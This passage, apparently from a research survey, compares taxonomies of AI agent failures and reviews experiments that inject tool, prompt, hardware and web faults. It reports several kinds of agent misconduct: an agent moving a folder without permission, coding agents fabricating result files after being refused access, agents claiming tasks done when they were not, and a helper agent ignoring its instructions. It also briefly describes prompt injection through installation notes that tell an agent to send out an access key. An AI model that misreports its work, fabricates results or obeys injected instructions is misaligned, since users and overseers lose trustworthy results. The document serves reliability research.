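The table classifies this run under five taxonomies, four of which appear in earlier sections. The fifth, *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), sorts failures by the capability the model lacked, such as using tools or finding information in a long history. The annotators assigned only the first label. The other four come from applying the published definitions to the printed log, and another reader might choose differently. The repairs are inferences from the labels.

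| Taxonomy | Sorts failures by | Label for this run | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Cause of the decisive error | False premise | Test assumptions before building on them |
| MAST | Patterns of behaviour in the run | Disobey task specification; step repetition; reasoning–action mismatch; incorrect verification | Check the folder's location before finishing |
| AgentRx | Type of the first unrecovered error | Misinterpretation of output | Return clearer error messages |
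| *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* | Missing capability | Knowledge failure | Tell the model that it has administrator rights |
| Shah et al. | Faulty software component | Platform and integration compatibility | Install `sudo`, or list the available programs |

All five labels are defensible, and each suggests a different repair. Two of them imply different things about the model. Zhao and colleagues call the error epistemic because the agent could have learned the truth from its environment. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* defines a knowledge failure as one in which the model lacks assumptions about its environment that the task leaves unstated. An agent that does not know it is the administrator also fits that definition.

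Which MAST labels apply depends on how accurate the published log is. At step 4 the agent wrote that it would try without `sudo`, but the command printed below repeats the `sudo` command from step 3. That would be a clear mismatch between reasoning and action, unless somebody copied the wrong line into the figure.

### What the labels leave out

A researcher can't always translate a taxonomy of symptoms into a taxonomy of causes, because some symptoms don't reliably indicate a cause. Shah et al. coded 385 software faults separately by type, symptom and root cause, then measured how often one went with another. Of 28 faults that showed up as failed installations, 26 came from changes in outside software that the agent depended on. But of 24 faults that showed up as odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeated steps or lost context, only 12 came from the most common cause, poor handling of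 the agent's state. Guessing that cause from the symptom would be wrong half the time, and most agent taxonomies describe odd behaviour of this kind.

Categories can overlap even within one scheme. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found a step in the TRAIL dataset where the model skipped a planned search and answered from memory. Annotators had labelled the step both "goal deviation", a planning error, and "instruction non-compliance", a reasoning error, and cited the same evidence for both. Counting the labels would therefore count one error twice.

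A scheme that allows only one label per run can give a compound failure the same label as a simple one. In the `sudo` run, the agent misread a message, moved the folder without permission, and accepted a check that ignored the location. AgentRx and the scheme from Zhao and colleagues record only one of these errors. MAST can record several, but not how they are linked.

A small "other" category does not show that a taxonomy would work for new failures. Zhao and colleagues put only 0.6% of decisive errors there, about seven out of 1,184, which shows that their causes fit the runs they studied. But a broad category can absorb a new kind of failure without anyone noticing, because almost any wrong belief can count as a false premise. Bi and colleagues' ten modes include no "other" category and no mode for misreading a tool's result, so an annotator would have to give the `sudo` run a label that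 fits loosely, such as overlooking information in the history.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) handles this better. Under its prompts, the labelling model must mark a failure as unmapped and give a reason when no category fits. The model may not invent new broad categories, so a person would still have to read the unmapped cases to find what they have in common.

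Few schemes record whether the agent could have recovered or how much harm the failure did. None of the six clusters in *Beyond the Leaderboard* covers recovery, although the paper reports that METR attributes longer task lengths mainly to better reliability and error recovery. Severity matters because the same error can have very different effects. If the agent in the `sudo` run had misread the message and then deleted a shared folder, most of these taxonomies would still give the failure the same label.

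*AgentAtlas* (2026) records the kind of mistake in one field and its impact, such as a privacy leak or a wrong final state, in another. The `sudo` run would be a misread observation that led to a wrong final state. *AgentAtlas* takes its main categories from AgentRx, with what it calls minor changes in terminology. But it lists "recovery failure", which has no equivalent among the nine AgentRx categories that Barke and colleagues published. Even schemes that share an origin may therefore need checking before anyone pools their counts.

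Labels for web agents and coding agents are even harder to match. Under Elnaffar and Rashidi's scheme for web agents, the `sudo` run would probably be a decision failure, because the agent had enough information and chose the wrong action. That category would also include most of the epistemic errors that Zhao and colleagues divide into five types. An agent that clicks the wrong one of two similar menus makes a grounding error. Zhao and colleagues' scheme has no category for grounding errors, so the click would probably count as a capability limitation, alongside badly written code.

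### Faults in the model, the scaffold or the pairing

Classifying failures by component seems to avoid some of these problems, since a developer has to repair a particular part. Shah et al. drew their 385 faults from 13,602 reports and code changes in 40 open-source Python projects, and sorted them by the part of the system involved:

| Part of the system | Faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Wrong model settings, faulty stopping rules |
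| Context and memory | 67 | Misparsed input, corrupted records |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Invalid tool calls, missing credentials |
| Infrastructure | 155 | Incompatible packages, suppressed error messages |

These published counts add up to 370, so the exact shares are uncertain. The large share for infrastructure also reflects the source, since people file reports about software that will not install but may never report an agent that quietly put a folder in the wrong place.

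A survey of 145 practitioners supports this suspicion. Of them, 122 said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. Asked what was missing, one respondent pointed to output that looks correct but is logically wrong, which fairly describes the `sudo` run. Others mentioned breakdowns between agents, work that stalled waiting for human approval, and agents that kept calling tools after finishing a task.

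A component outside the model can also cause a failure that looks like the model's mistake. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for computer-use agents, compared models' commands with the actions their scaffolds performed. In one case, a Gemini model issued a command to scroll down by five clicks of the mouse wheel, but the scaffold scrolled up by 600. All six repetitions of a scrolling test failed before the developers corrected the scaffold, and all six passed afterwards. An annotator with only screenshots would see the agent scrolling the wrong way and could easily blame its grounding or planning.

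Some bugs appear only when the model behaves in a particular way and the scaffold handles that behaviour badly. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 3,037 actively discussed reports from four projects and found such bugs in 255 of them (8.4%). In one, a main agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, started a helper and gave it a copy of the whole conversation. The helper ignored the instruction to do only its own task, mistook itself for the main agent, and started more helpers. The bug would not have occurred if the model had followed the instruction, or if the scaffold had not copied the conversation or had limited which agents could start helpers.

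Chen and colleagues label each bug twice, by what the user saw and by what the model did to trigger it. The two labels are largely independent. When a model gave a tool unexpected inputs, LangChain, a framework for building agents, crashed in 11 of 12 cases. In Gemini-CLI, Google's coding tool, the most common result was a loop of retries, in 13 of 29 cases. A taxonomy based on symptoms would separate these crashes and loops, which a taxonomy based on the model's behaviour would group together.

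The largest group of these bugs, 108 of the 255, produced wrong results with no crash, warning or retry. Responsibility was often disputed. Users tended to ask for safeguards in the scaffold, while developers sometimes blamed the model or were slow to respond. The component blamed in a report may therefore depend on who wrote it.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in each of four scaffolds on the same tasks, although one model lacked the image support that two of the six benchmarks required. In Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36% of 45 SWE-bench tasks and MiniMax M3 solved 31%. In OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 32% of the same tasks and MiniMax solved 63%. Two researchers who each used a different one of these scaffolds would reach opposite conclusions about which model was better.

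They also measured how often a run ended normally and left a result that the grader could read, whether or not it was correct. Let v(m, h) be that rate for model m in scaffold h, and let a dot stand for an average over all the models or all the scaffolds. The part that neither average explains is

Δ(m, h) = v(m, h) − v(m, ·) − v(·, h) + v(·, ·)

If the model and the scaffold are each five percentage points below the overall average, their pairing should be ten points below it. Δ is the difference between the actual rate and that prediction. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, it was −17.6 points on the SWE-bench tasks and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long histories. Neither component alone explains such a gap, and the two work badly together on only one of the benchmarks.

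The same study shows how a behavioural label can lead readers to blame the wrong component. On ClawMark, a set of simulated office tasks that last several days, Kimi sometimes announced an action in its reasoning and then produced neither the action nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of runs in the scaffold Pi CLI and 6.75% in Codex CLI, but never in OpenCode or DeepAgents. In MAST, this would count as a mismatch between reasoning and action, which suggests a weakness in the model, yet the problem disappeared when Kimi ran in OpenCode or DeepAgents. It was also not the main reason for failure, since Kimi scored about 12 out of 100 in both Pi CLI and Codex CLI, and within each scaffold the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest.

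*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) divides the scaffold into seven layers and uses them to connect evidence in a failed run to the part that may need repair. This is more precise than blaming the scaffold as a whole, but it doesn't determine which side to repair in the case of the Codex helpers, where a change on either side would have been enough.

### Why attacks have their own catalogues

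Security researchers usually list attacks separately from ordinary failures. In 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI. It broadly divides failures into security and safety, and separates those new to agents from those already known in earlier AI systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also classes some categories as adversarial, including prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and memory poisoning, where an attacker corrupts what the agent has stored.

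It may not be possible to tell from a run's log whether a failure came from an attack or an honest mistake. Suppose a coding agent follows a project's installation notes, which tell it to send an access key to an outside address. This is prompt injection if an attacker wrote the notes, but an honest mistake if an employee wrote them years ago for a server that now belongs to someone else. The agent takes the same steps in both cases, and both users need protection from the same action, but the user who was attacked also needs to find the attacker's other messages.

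*Beyond the Leaderboard* puts attacks and unsafe responses to vague instructions in one cluster. It cites a 2024 test of 1,054 cases in which an agent based on GPT-4 followed injected instructions about 24% of the time, or 47% when the attacker reinforced the wording. These rates cannot go into a table with the other failure shares, because how often an agent fails this way depends on how often and how well somebody attacks it, as well as on how vulnerable it is.

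### The case for keeping several taxonomies

Taxonomies also differ because people use them for different purposes, and no single set of labels can be best for all of them. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* focuses on which capability the scaffold must supply, because its goal is to make a cheap model do the work of an expensive one. An engineer on call needs to know which component to fix. A security team needs to know whether an outsider was involved, and a researcher who compares models needs categories that stay the same from one system to the next.

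Cemri and several of the other researchers behind MAST have since argued against relying on one fixed list. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a program that uses language models to build a separate taxonomy for each agent system from that system's runs. Only three broad groups are the same for every system, and they sort failures by whether the remedy is to change the scaffold, change an agent's role or supply knowledge of the subject. Four model annotators must then agree, with an average kappa of at least 0.75, when they apply the new list to unseen runs.

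They built lists for six subject areas and measured the overlap between each pair with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of modes that two lists share by the number of different modes in both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap was 0.14, about what two lists of 12 modes would score if they had three in common (3 of 21 distinct modes). Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues conclude that a general list cannot anticipate failures such as choosing the wrong kind of algorithm in a programming contest. Some of the difference could come from naming, however, because a language model may describe the same failure in different words on different occasions. Comparing two lists built separately for the same subject would show how much.

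The practical advantage of a tailored list over MAST is modest so far. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues had SWE-agent review its own work on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks. It solved 60% with free-form criticism, 68% with MAST and 70%, or one more task, with its tailored list. When a judge picked the best of five attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the tailored lists beat MAST by 3.4 to 4.5 percentage points in two scaffolds. A general list therefore seems to provide much of the benefit. A tailored one adds a little more but prevents detailed comparisons between systems, because they then share only the three broad groups.

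Attempts to cover the whole field also tend to produce more taxonomies. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that older software taxonomies do not show where in an agent's workflow a failure occurred, and that lists of language-model risks usually describe only the model or the final result. It proposes another taxonomy, organised by workflow stage.

### What a shared record of a failure would contain

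Researchers could keep their different taxonomies and still pool their evidence if they agreed on which facts to record about each run. Anyone could then relabel old runs under a new taxonomy. The table lists a workable minimum set of facts, filled in for the `sudo` run.

| What to record | Entry for the `sudo` run |
|---|---|
| Model, scaffold, environment and date | Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE, on a Terminal-Bench task, 2025 or later |
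| Request and conditions | Create `/srv/shared` with a user group and access rules |
| Model's responses and the actions actually carried out | Full log of both |
| Every known error, with its step and evidence | Misread a message (steps 2–3); built the folder elsewhere (by step 10); ignored the location in the final check |
| Links between errors | The first led to the second, and the third left it undetected |
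| Recovery | None seen; the agent could have looked for `/srv/shared` at step 3 |
| Effects, and whether someone can undo them | Folder in the wrong place; easy to move |
| Outside interference | No sign of any |
| Labels, the scheme used, and who applied it | False premise; Zhao and colleagues' nine causes; drafted by a model and settled by two people |

Software can fill in the first three rows automatically. Recording the executed actions separately from the model's responses would reveal faults like the reversed scrolling, which would not appear in a log of the responses alone.

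The rows on errors, links and recovery require judgement, and most existing datasets lack them. A link such as "the first led to the second" is a causal claim, so the record should state whether it rests on someone's reading of the log or on an experiment that removed the first error. The row for labels should also allow "no category fits", with a short description in ordinary words. Researchers could then search those descriptions for new kinds of failure, which they cannot do with only a count of "other".

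## Experiments that inject one fault at a time

### What injection adds to recorded runs

Recorded runs show which errors accompany failure, but not whether those errors caused it. Suppose runs that contain a timeout fail more often than runs without one. The timeouts may have caused the failures, or hard tasks may simply need more tool calls and so meet more timeouts. Fault injection can separate these explanations. A researcher runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without a deliberate fault and compares the results:

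effect of the fault = success rate without it − success rate with it

These experiments keep the task, model and scaffold the same, so any difference between runs with and without the fault comes from the fault or from chance. A model can act differently each time it attempts a task, so researchers average over many tasks or repeat each one.

The Who&When annotators had to imagine what would have happened if an agent had not made a mistake. In an injection experiment, researchers add a mistake and run the agent to see what changes. This can't show how often the mistake occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers choose how often to add it.

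### Choices in designing a fault

An explicit fault comes with an error message, such as "service unavailable". A silent fault produces a normal-looking reply with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Faults also differ in how long they last. A retry can overcome a transient fault, but if the fault is permanent, the agent must try another approach or stop.

Researchers can place a fault in a tool's reply, on a web page, in the agent's instructions or inside the model, and they choose when it occurs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives each fault a probability, an effect on the tool's reply and a label for whether retrying can work. If every call can fail at random, an agent that makes more calls will meet more faults, which complicates comparisons between agents. Placing the fault at a fixed point in the task avoids this problem.

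The correct response to a fault depends on whether the agent can still complete the task. *ENVS* (2026) adds notifications, dialogs and a second user's activity to OSWorld's desktop tasks, but none of these interruptions makes a task impossible. Other tests include faults that the agent cannot work around, and they give it credit for stopping and reporting the problem.

### Explicit and silent tool faults

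*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) crosses both distinctions in ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Each task requires a chain of calls, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and sending the result. The agent attempts every task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault.

In a quarter of the tasks, each step has only one suitable tool, so the correct response to a permanent fault is to stop. In the rest, more than one tool or combination of tools can do part of the task. The first one the agent tries fails, so no agent can avoid the fault by luck.

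The main measure of recovery covers only runs in which the agent met the fault:

recovery rate = runs with a valid recovery / runs that met the fault

Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested nine models in June 2026. Three were commercial (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and six were open models, which anyone can download (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.7 and three Qwen models). The table gives the average recovery rate across all nine and the success rates of two. The "warned" columns use a prompt that tells the agent tools may fail, asks it to check whether results make sense, and allows it to stop. The recovery rates for silent faults are calculated from the published averages and differences.

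| Fault | Recovery, all models, warned | Sonnet 4.6 success | Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro success | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Explicit, transient | 81.4% | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Explicit, permanent | 38.1% | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, transient | 27.7% | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 17.6% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

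Silent faults did much more damage than explicit ones. Without a warning, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on only 5.8% of tasks with a silent fault that a retry would have fixed. Most agents accepted the wrong result and built on it. Recognising a fault was not always enough, since the recovery rate for explicit permanent faults was also below 40%.

Prompting helps only partly, as Zhu, Ma and colleagues conclude, but it helped the stronger models a lot. Gemini's success with silent transient faults rose from 6.8% to 43.3%, so it could detect many wrong results once it was told to look for them. Some of the gain may come from the permission to stop, because the standard prompt tells agents to complete every part of the task. The study used the warned prompt only on tasks that contained a fault, so it doesn't show how often a warned agent would reject a correct result.

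Agents recovered best when a single alternative was available. They did worse on tasks with no alternative, and also on longer tasks with several branches. Zhu, Ma and colleagues say that failing agents waste many calls, and they measure this with a recovery cost. For a run that needed c calls after the fault when c* would have been enough, the cost is

cost = 1 − c* / max(c, c*) if the run succeeds, and 1 if it fails

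An agent that succeeds with eight calls when six would have been enough has a cost of 0.25. An agent that gives up at once has a cost of 1, as does one that makes twenty useless calls. High average costs therefore partly reflect the low success rate, and we can't conclude from them alone that agents kept searching.

Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. This suggests that size alone does little to improve recovery. The ratio between the two gains is very uncertain because there are only six models, and they also differ in design and training.

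*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) also reports an unintended fault in ToolMaze's own software. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, ToolMaze ran only the first but kept all of them in the record, so the others later appeared to the model as if they had run. This would have penalised models that tend to group their calls, and it may have lowered some of the original scores. The later study corrected the record and reran the affected tasks. It also made a version in which the silent transient fault lasts for two calls, because repeating the call once always gets past the original fault.

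### How the error message reaches the model

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the content of an explicit error the same and changed where it appeared. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading commercial models.

Their main tests used three kinds of error, each with its own correct response. After a temporary failure, the agent should repeat the call. After an error that names a wrong input, it should correct that input. If the tool refuses permission, it should stop and tell the user.

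A scaffold normally passes an error to the model in a tool message, the part of the conversation reserved for tool results. When errors arrived this way, five of the first six models retried the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. Woo and colleagues then deleted the failed call from the record and described it in a note within the user's message. With this change, the same five models responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors almost every time. Adding a sentence of guidance, such as a statement that a retry should succeed, also helped five of the six.

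Deleting the failed call had a serious side effect on Llama models. After being denied permission, Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool message, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. It stopped every time when the failed call stayed in the record and the note followed in a new user message. With the failed call deleted, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not stop in any of 60 attempts, even though it was told not to call any tool again.

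Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 places in real coding sessions. When the failed call stayed in the record and a new message followed, two Qwen models took the correct next action in 56% and 58% of cases, 34 percentage points higher than with the ordinary tool message. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the 30 places came from only six sessions.

They then wrote software that detects errors and adds the new message automatically. On ToolMaze's explicit faults, the software raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. Its detection rules gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of the errors and no guidance for 66.3%. A version given the type of every injected fault scored 17 to 19 points higher. On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks with both explicit and silent faults, the software made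 no measurable difference.

The most practical result comes from a small test in which a clear instruction to stop kept a coding agent from inventing results after it was refused access to a data service. The agent ran six tasks on each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Without the instruction, it reported the problem in seven of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other five. With the instruction, it reported the problem in all 12 and wrote no file. The five invented files fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that coding agents often fabricate results once they can no longer succeed.

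The guidance tells the model which action to take, so these tests partly measure whether the model follows it, and are weaker evidence of whether it can diagnose an error unaided. Moving an error into a user message is also risky because models tend to give user messages more authority. An attacker who controlled a tool's error text could use it to give the agent instructions.

Telling an agent about a silent fault can also help. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.7 Max on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults. A monitor added a notice to the wrong result, naming the condition the result had broken and the tools the agent could use to recover. Woo and colleagues report that success rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. More than two-thirds of the runs still failed, so an agent may be unable to carry out the rest of the task even when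 it is told about the fault.

### Faults in the instructions

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) placed faults in the prompt. A single Claude agent did a chain of calculations in which each stage used the result of the previous one. They describe the five injected faults as MAST failure modes, although MAST's list has no mode for a failed tool call. A second version presented the same calculations as a loan application that passed from an intake officer to an approval manager.

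The table shows how often the final result was correct, out of 30 runs for each fault and setting.

| Injected fault | Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic | Sonnet 4.6, loan | Opus 4.8, arithmetic | Haiku 4.5, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call fails | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Delegation is ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Context contains wrong information | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sub-agents' results conflict | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
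| An action comes too early | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed, the agent recovered fully by doing the calculation itself, but only because the arithmetic was easy. An agent could not work out today's flight prices if a search tool failed. When the instruction was ambiguous, the agent sometimes guessed the intended operation correctly. With 30 runs, a measured rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13% to 47%.

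Retrying did not help with the hidden faults. Chen, Gu and colleagues conclude that agents need to detect and locate such faults before they try again. Their experiment supports this only for faults that persist, because the fault stayed in the prompt during the retry. If a sub-agent had instead made a chance mistake, running it again might have produced the right value.

The zeros also depend on what information the agent had. In a follow-up test, Chen, Gu and colleagues gave the agent the correct value from the previous stage and allowed it to repair the error, and it recovered from 67% of the harder faults. With the same permission but without that value, it recovered from 8%. Even a better model cannot detect that a 42 in a list of intermediate results has been changed to 47 if nothing else in the record contradicts it. Many of ToolMaze's silent faults, by contrast, involve an impossible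 value or a contradiction that a careful reader could notice.

### Faults inside the model

A computer's memory can occasionally corrupt the numbers, called weights, that make up a model. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) simulated this by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The altered weight stayed in place for the whole run, so the agent had to recover using the same damaged model.

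One experiment measured recovery in Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite 4.1-30B on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools and may meet hostile instructions. Some damaged models produced malformed tool calls. After such calls, the two Qwen models still completed the task in 24.4% and 25.9% of cases, and Granite in 3.3%. Some agents recovered by noticing that the intended change had not happened and issuing a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch.

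No agent recovered from runaway output (one token repeated until the model reaches its limit), because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A scaffold that discarded the output and tried again might do better, although the weight would still be damaged.

Most random faults did little harm. On HomeBench, a set of smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. But across all three benchmarks, the faults increased the amount of text the model generated by 38%, and the rare runs with runaway output accounted for 96% of that increase. A few faults led to fluent, valid actions with the wrong content, such as an incorrect number, which the rest of the system can't distinguish from any other silent fault.

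### Faults on web pages

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested web agents by placing a program between the browser and the website. The program can delay a page or replace it with an error page without changing the agent or the site. All the main runs used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three benchmarks with their own scaffolds. The "refresh" columns show results when the prompt told the agent to reload the page after a temporary error.

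| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, refresh | Server error | Server error, refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, many agents responded to a network error by immediately reporting that the task was impossible, which cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2. On WebVoyager, telling agents to refresh the page removed almost all of the damage. On REAL, which uses copies of popular sites, the same instruction made agents continue for 19 steps instead of six after a network error, but they succeeded no more often.

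The scaffold also had a large effect. WebVoyager's agent goes to Google when it meets an error, which works if one site's server has failed but not if the connection is down. This probably explains why its success rate fell to 30% with server errors and 2% with connection errors. The server-error results on WebVoyager need some caution, because the paper's text gives a gain of 0.25% from the refresh instruction, while its table shows 11 percentage points.

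Agents found it harder to recognise a fault when a page loaded without some of its working parts than when it showed an error. Some agents kept clicking buttons that did nothing, especially when the model received no screenshots.

These success rates are too old to describe current agents. *StressWeb* (2026) uses a similar design. It runs each task on a clean site and again with changes to what the agent sees, what an action means or whether an action takes effect. According to *AgentHeal* (2026), StressWeb found that such changes widen the gap between how often agents claim success and how often they achieve it. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' results on altered websites, where text-based agents using 2026 models often declared a task finished when a change was missing.

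Agents can also misidentify the cause of a fault. In *AgentHijack* (2026), a small computer-use model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, often treated its own previous action as the cause when something outside its control had closed or minimised a window. An agent that makes this mistake may undo a correct step. *AgentHeal* tests whether agents can find the same information elsewhere when they meet a login wall, CAPTCHA or removed page that they can't get past by retrying.

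### When agreement hides failure

After a fault, a scaffold may have several options, such as retrying, checking the current result or replacing the agent. To compare them, researchers can restore the same failed state and try each option several times. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate rounds of testing can keep choosing the same winner, making the comparison look reliable, even when almost nothing works.

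Suppose retrying succeeds with probability 0.9 and replacing the agent with probability 0.8. In one trial of each, there are three possible results:

- Only the retry succeeds: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Only the replacement succeeds: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- Both succeed or both fail: 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

Now suppose the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1:

- Only the retry succeeds: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Only the replacement succeeds: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
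- Both succeed or both fail: 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74

A record of the winners and ties looks the same in both cases, however many trials the researchers run. Xu and colleagues prove that any two success probabilities p₁ and p₂ produce the same record as 1 − p₂ and 1 − p₁. Researchers need the average success rate to tell the cases apart, which is 0.85 in the first and 0.15 in the second.

One experiment used 12 failed states from Terminal-Bench tasks. Three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol) tried each of three options eight times from each state, 864 attempts in all. With one trial of each option per round, Luna's rounds agreed on the best option 85.4% of the time, but the chosen option succeeded in only 1.4% of later attempts. Whenever the rounds agreed, all three options had tied at zero successes. With four trials per round, Luna's agreement fell to 66.7% but the success rate stayed at 1.4%,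 so the drop in agreement did not mean that recovery had become worse.

The low success rates are weak evidence about the models' ability to repair failures. In 487 of the 864 attempts, the model did not follow the test's required format, and only 364 attempts reached the program that checks the result. This doesn't affect the mathematical point.

Xu and colleagues say that recovery benchmarks commonly measure agreement on the best option, and they give ToolMaze as an example. But Zhu, Ma and colleagues report success and recovery rates directly, so the ToolMaze results above do not have this weakness. ToolMaze recovery rates still can't be compared directly with those of Rubey and colleagues, because ToolMaze can count a well-judged decision to stop as a recovery, whereas Rubey and colleagues require the agent to complete the task.

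### What injected faults leave out

Many injected faults are easier to recognise than the problems agents meet in use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 90% of the injected faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, all of which produce an error. The other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty replies. The test never injects a complete, plausible reply with the wrong content. An agent could do well on it and still accept almost every silent fault in ToolMaze.

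Most of these experiments also study one fault at a time, so their results can't show whether an agent that handles a timeout and a wrong price separately can handle both together. Only a few tests inject several faults at once, and Zhu, Ma and colleagues leave chains of failures, in which one silent error sets off others, for future work.

Tool faults are also only a small part of what goes wrong in recorded runs. Zhao and colleagues traced far fewer decisive errors to obstacles in the environment than to false premises. Tool faults may be more common than this suggests, because agents repair many of them before they become decisive. Even so, an agent that recovers well from a failed tool may do badly at questioning its own assumptions.

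Simulated tools usually leave out uncertainty about whether a failed call took effect. In most tests, a call that times out has done nothing, so repeating it is safe. But a real payment service may take the money and then fail to send its reply, and an agent that has learned to retry after every timeout would pay twice. Woo and colleagues warn that their own retry guidance is safe only for calls that an agent can repeat without further effects.

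## When several failures combine

When a run contains several faults, each may do the damage it would have done alone, or they may interact and together do more or less damage than their separate effects would predict. If they don't interact, single-fault tests can predict how an agent will cope with several at once. But an agent can pass every single-fault test and still fail when two interacting faults occur together.

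### A model in which errors are independent

Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability e and recovers from each error with probability r. Suppose also that any error it does not recover from ruins the run. If the steps are independent, the probability of success after n steps is

success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

Here e(1 − r) is the chance that a step leaves a lasting error. The table uses e = 0.05.

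| Recovery probability r | Chance of a lasting error per step | Success after 50 steps | Steps until success drops below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 0.55 | 2.25% | 32% | 31 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 78% | 139 |

The middle row is close to the share of errors that desktop agents repaired in ReInBench. The last column adapts a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* for models that never correct themselves. If each step is right with probability p, the success rate falls to s after H steps, where

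H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Recovery changes the per-step success rate from p to 1 − e(1 − r), where e is the error rate per step and r is the fraction of errors the agent repairs. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors instead of 80% can therefore work for about twice as long, the same gain as halving its error rate.

Real results can differ from this model even if errors do not interact, because tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of a lasting error at each step on half of its tasks and a 4% chance on the other half. The average is 2.25%, as in the middle row, but the agent completes 45% of 50-step tasks instead of 32%, because it completes most of the easy half. Results can also differ because some lasting errors are harmless, as in the ReInBench runs.

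Success can fall steeply on longer tasks even when errors are independent, so a steep decline does not show that errors interact. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that failure compounds non-linearly with task length, and that agents that are good at the parts of a task do not reliably succeed at the whole. Independent errors would produce both patterns. One of their examples is TravelPlanner, a 2024 test in which GPT-4 produced a successful travel plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. An agent with a 60% chance of meeting each of ten independent constraints would also meet all ten only 0.6% of the time.

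### How one error leads to another

An error can cause others because later steps build on it. Chen and colleagues measured this by planting one fault in the first stage of their calculation chains, which had three to seven stages. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the chains 750 times and counted how many later stages came out wrong.

The average number of corrupted stages across four of the five kinds of fault rose from 0.93 in the shortest chains to 4.67 in the longest. Wrong information in the context, conflicting results and premature actions corrupted every later stage. Ambiguous instructions did slightly less damage, and failed tool calls corrupted no later stages.

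Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this growth partly follows from the design. If every stage depends on the one before, a wrong value must spread unless the agent corrects it. Steps in a coding task often depend less on each other, since a wrong file path affects only the steps that use that file. Cascades still make error counts misleading, because a log with five wrong results may contain only one original error. A developer who counted all five as separate errors would estimate e far too high.

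One error can also hide another, as the incomplete final check did in the `sudo` run. Tool faults could combine in a similar way. Suppose a price service times out, then returns a wrong price on the second call. The agent may assume the service has recovered and accept the price without checking it. A test that used only timeouts would not reveal this problem.

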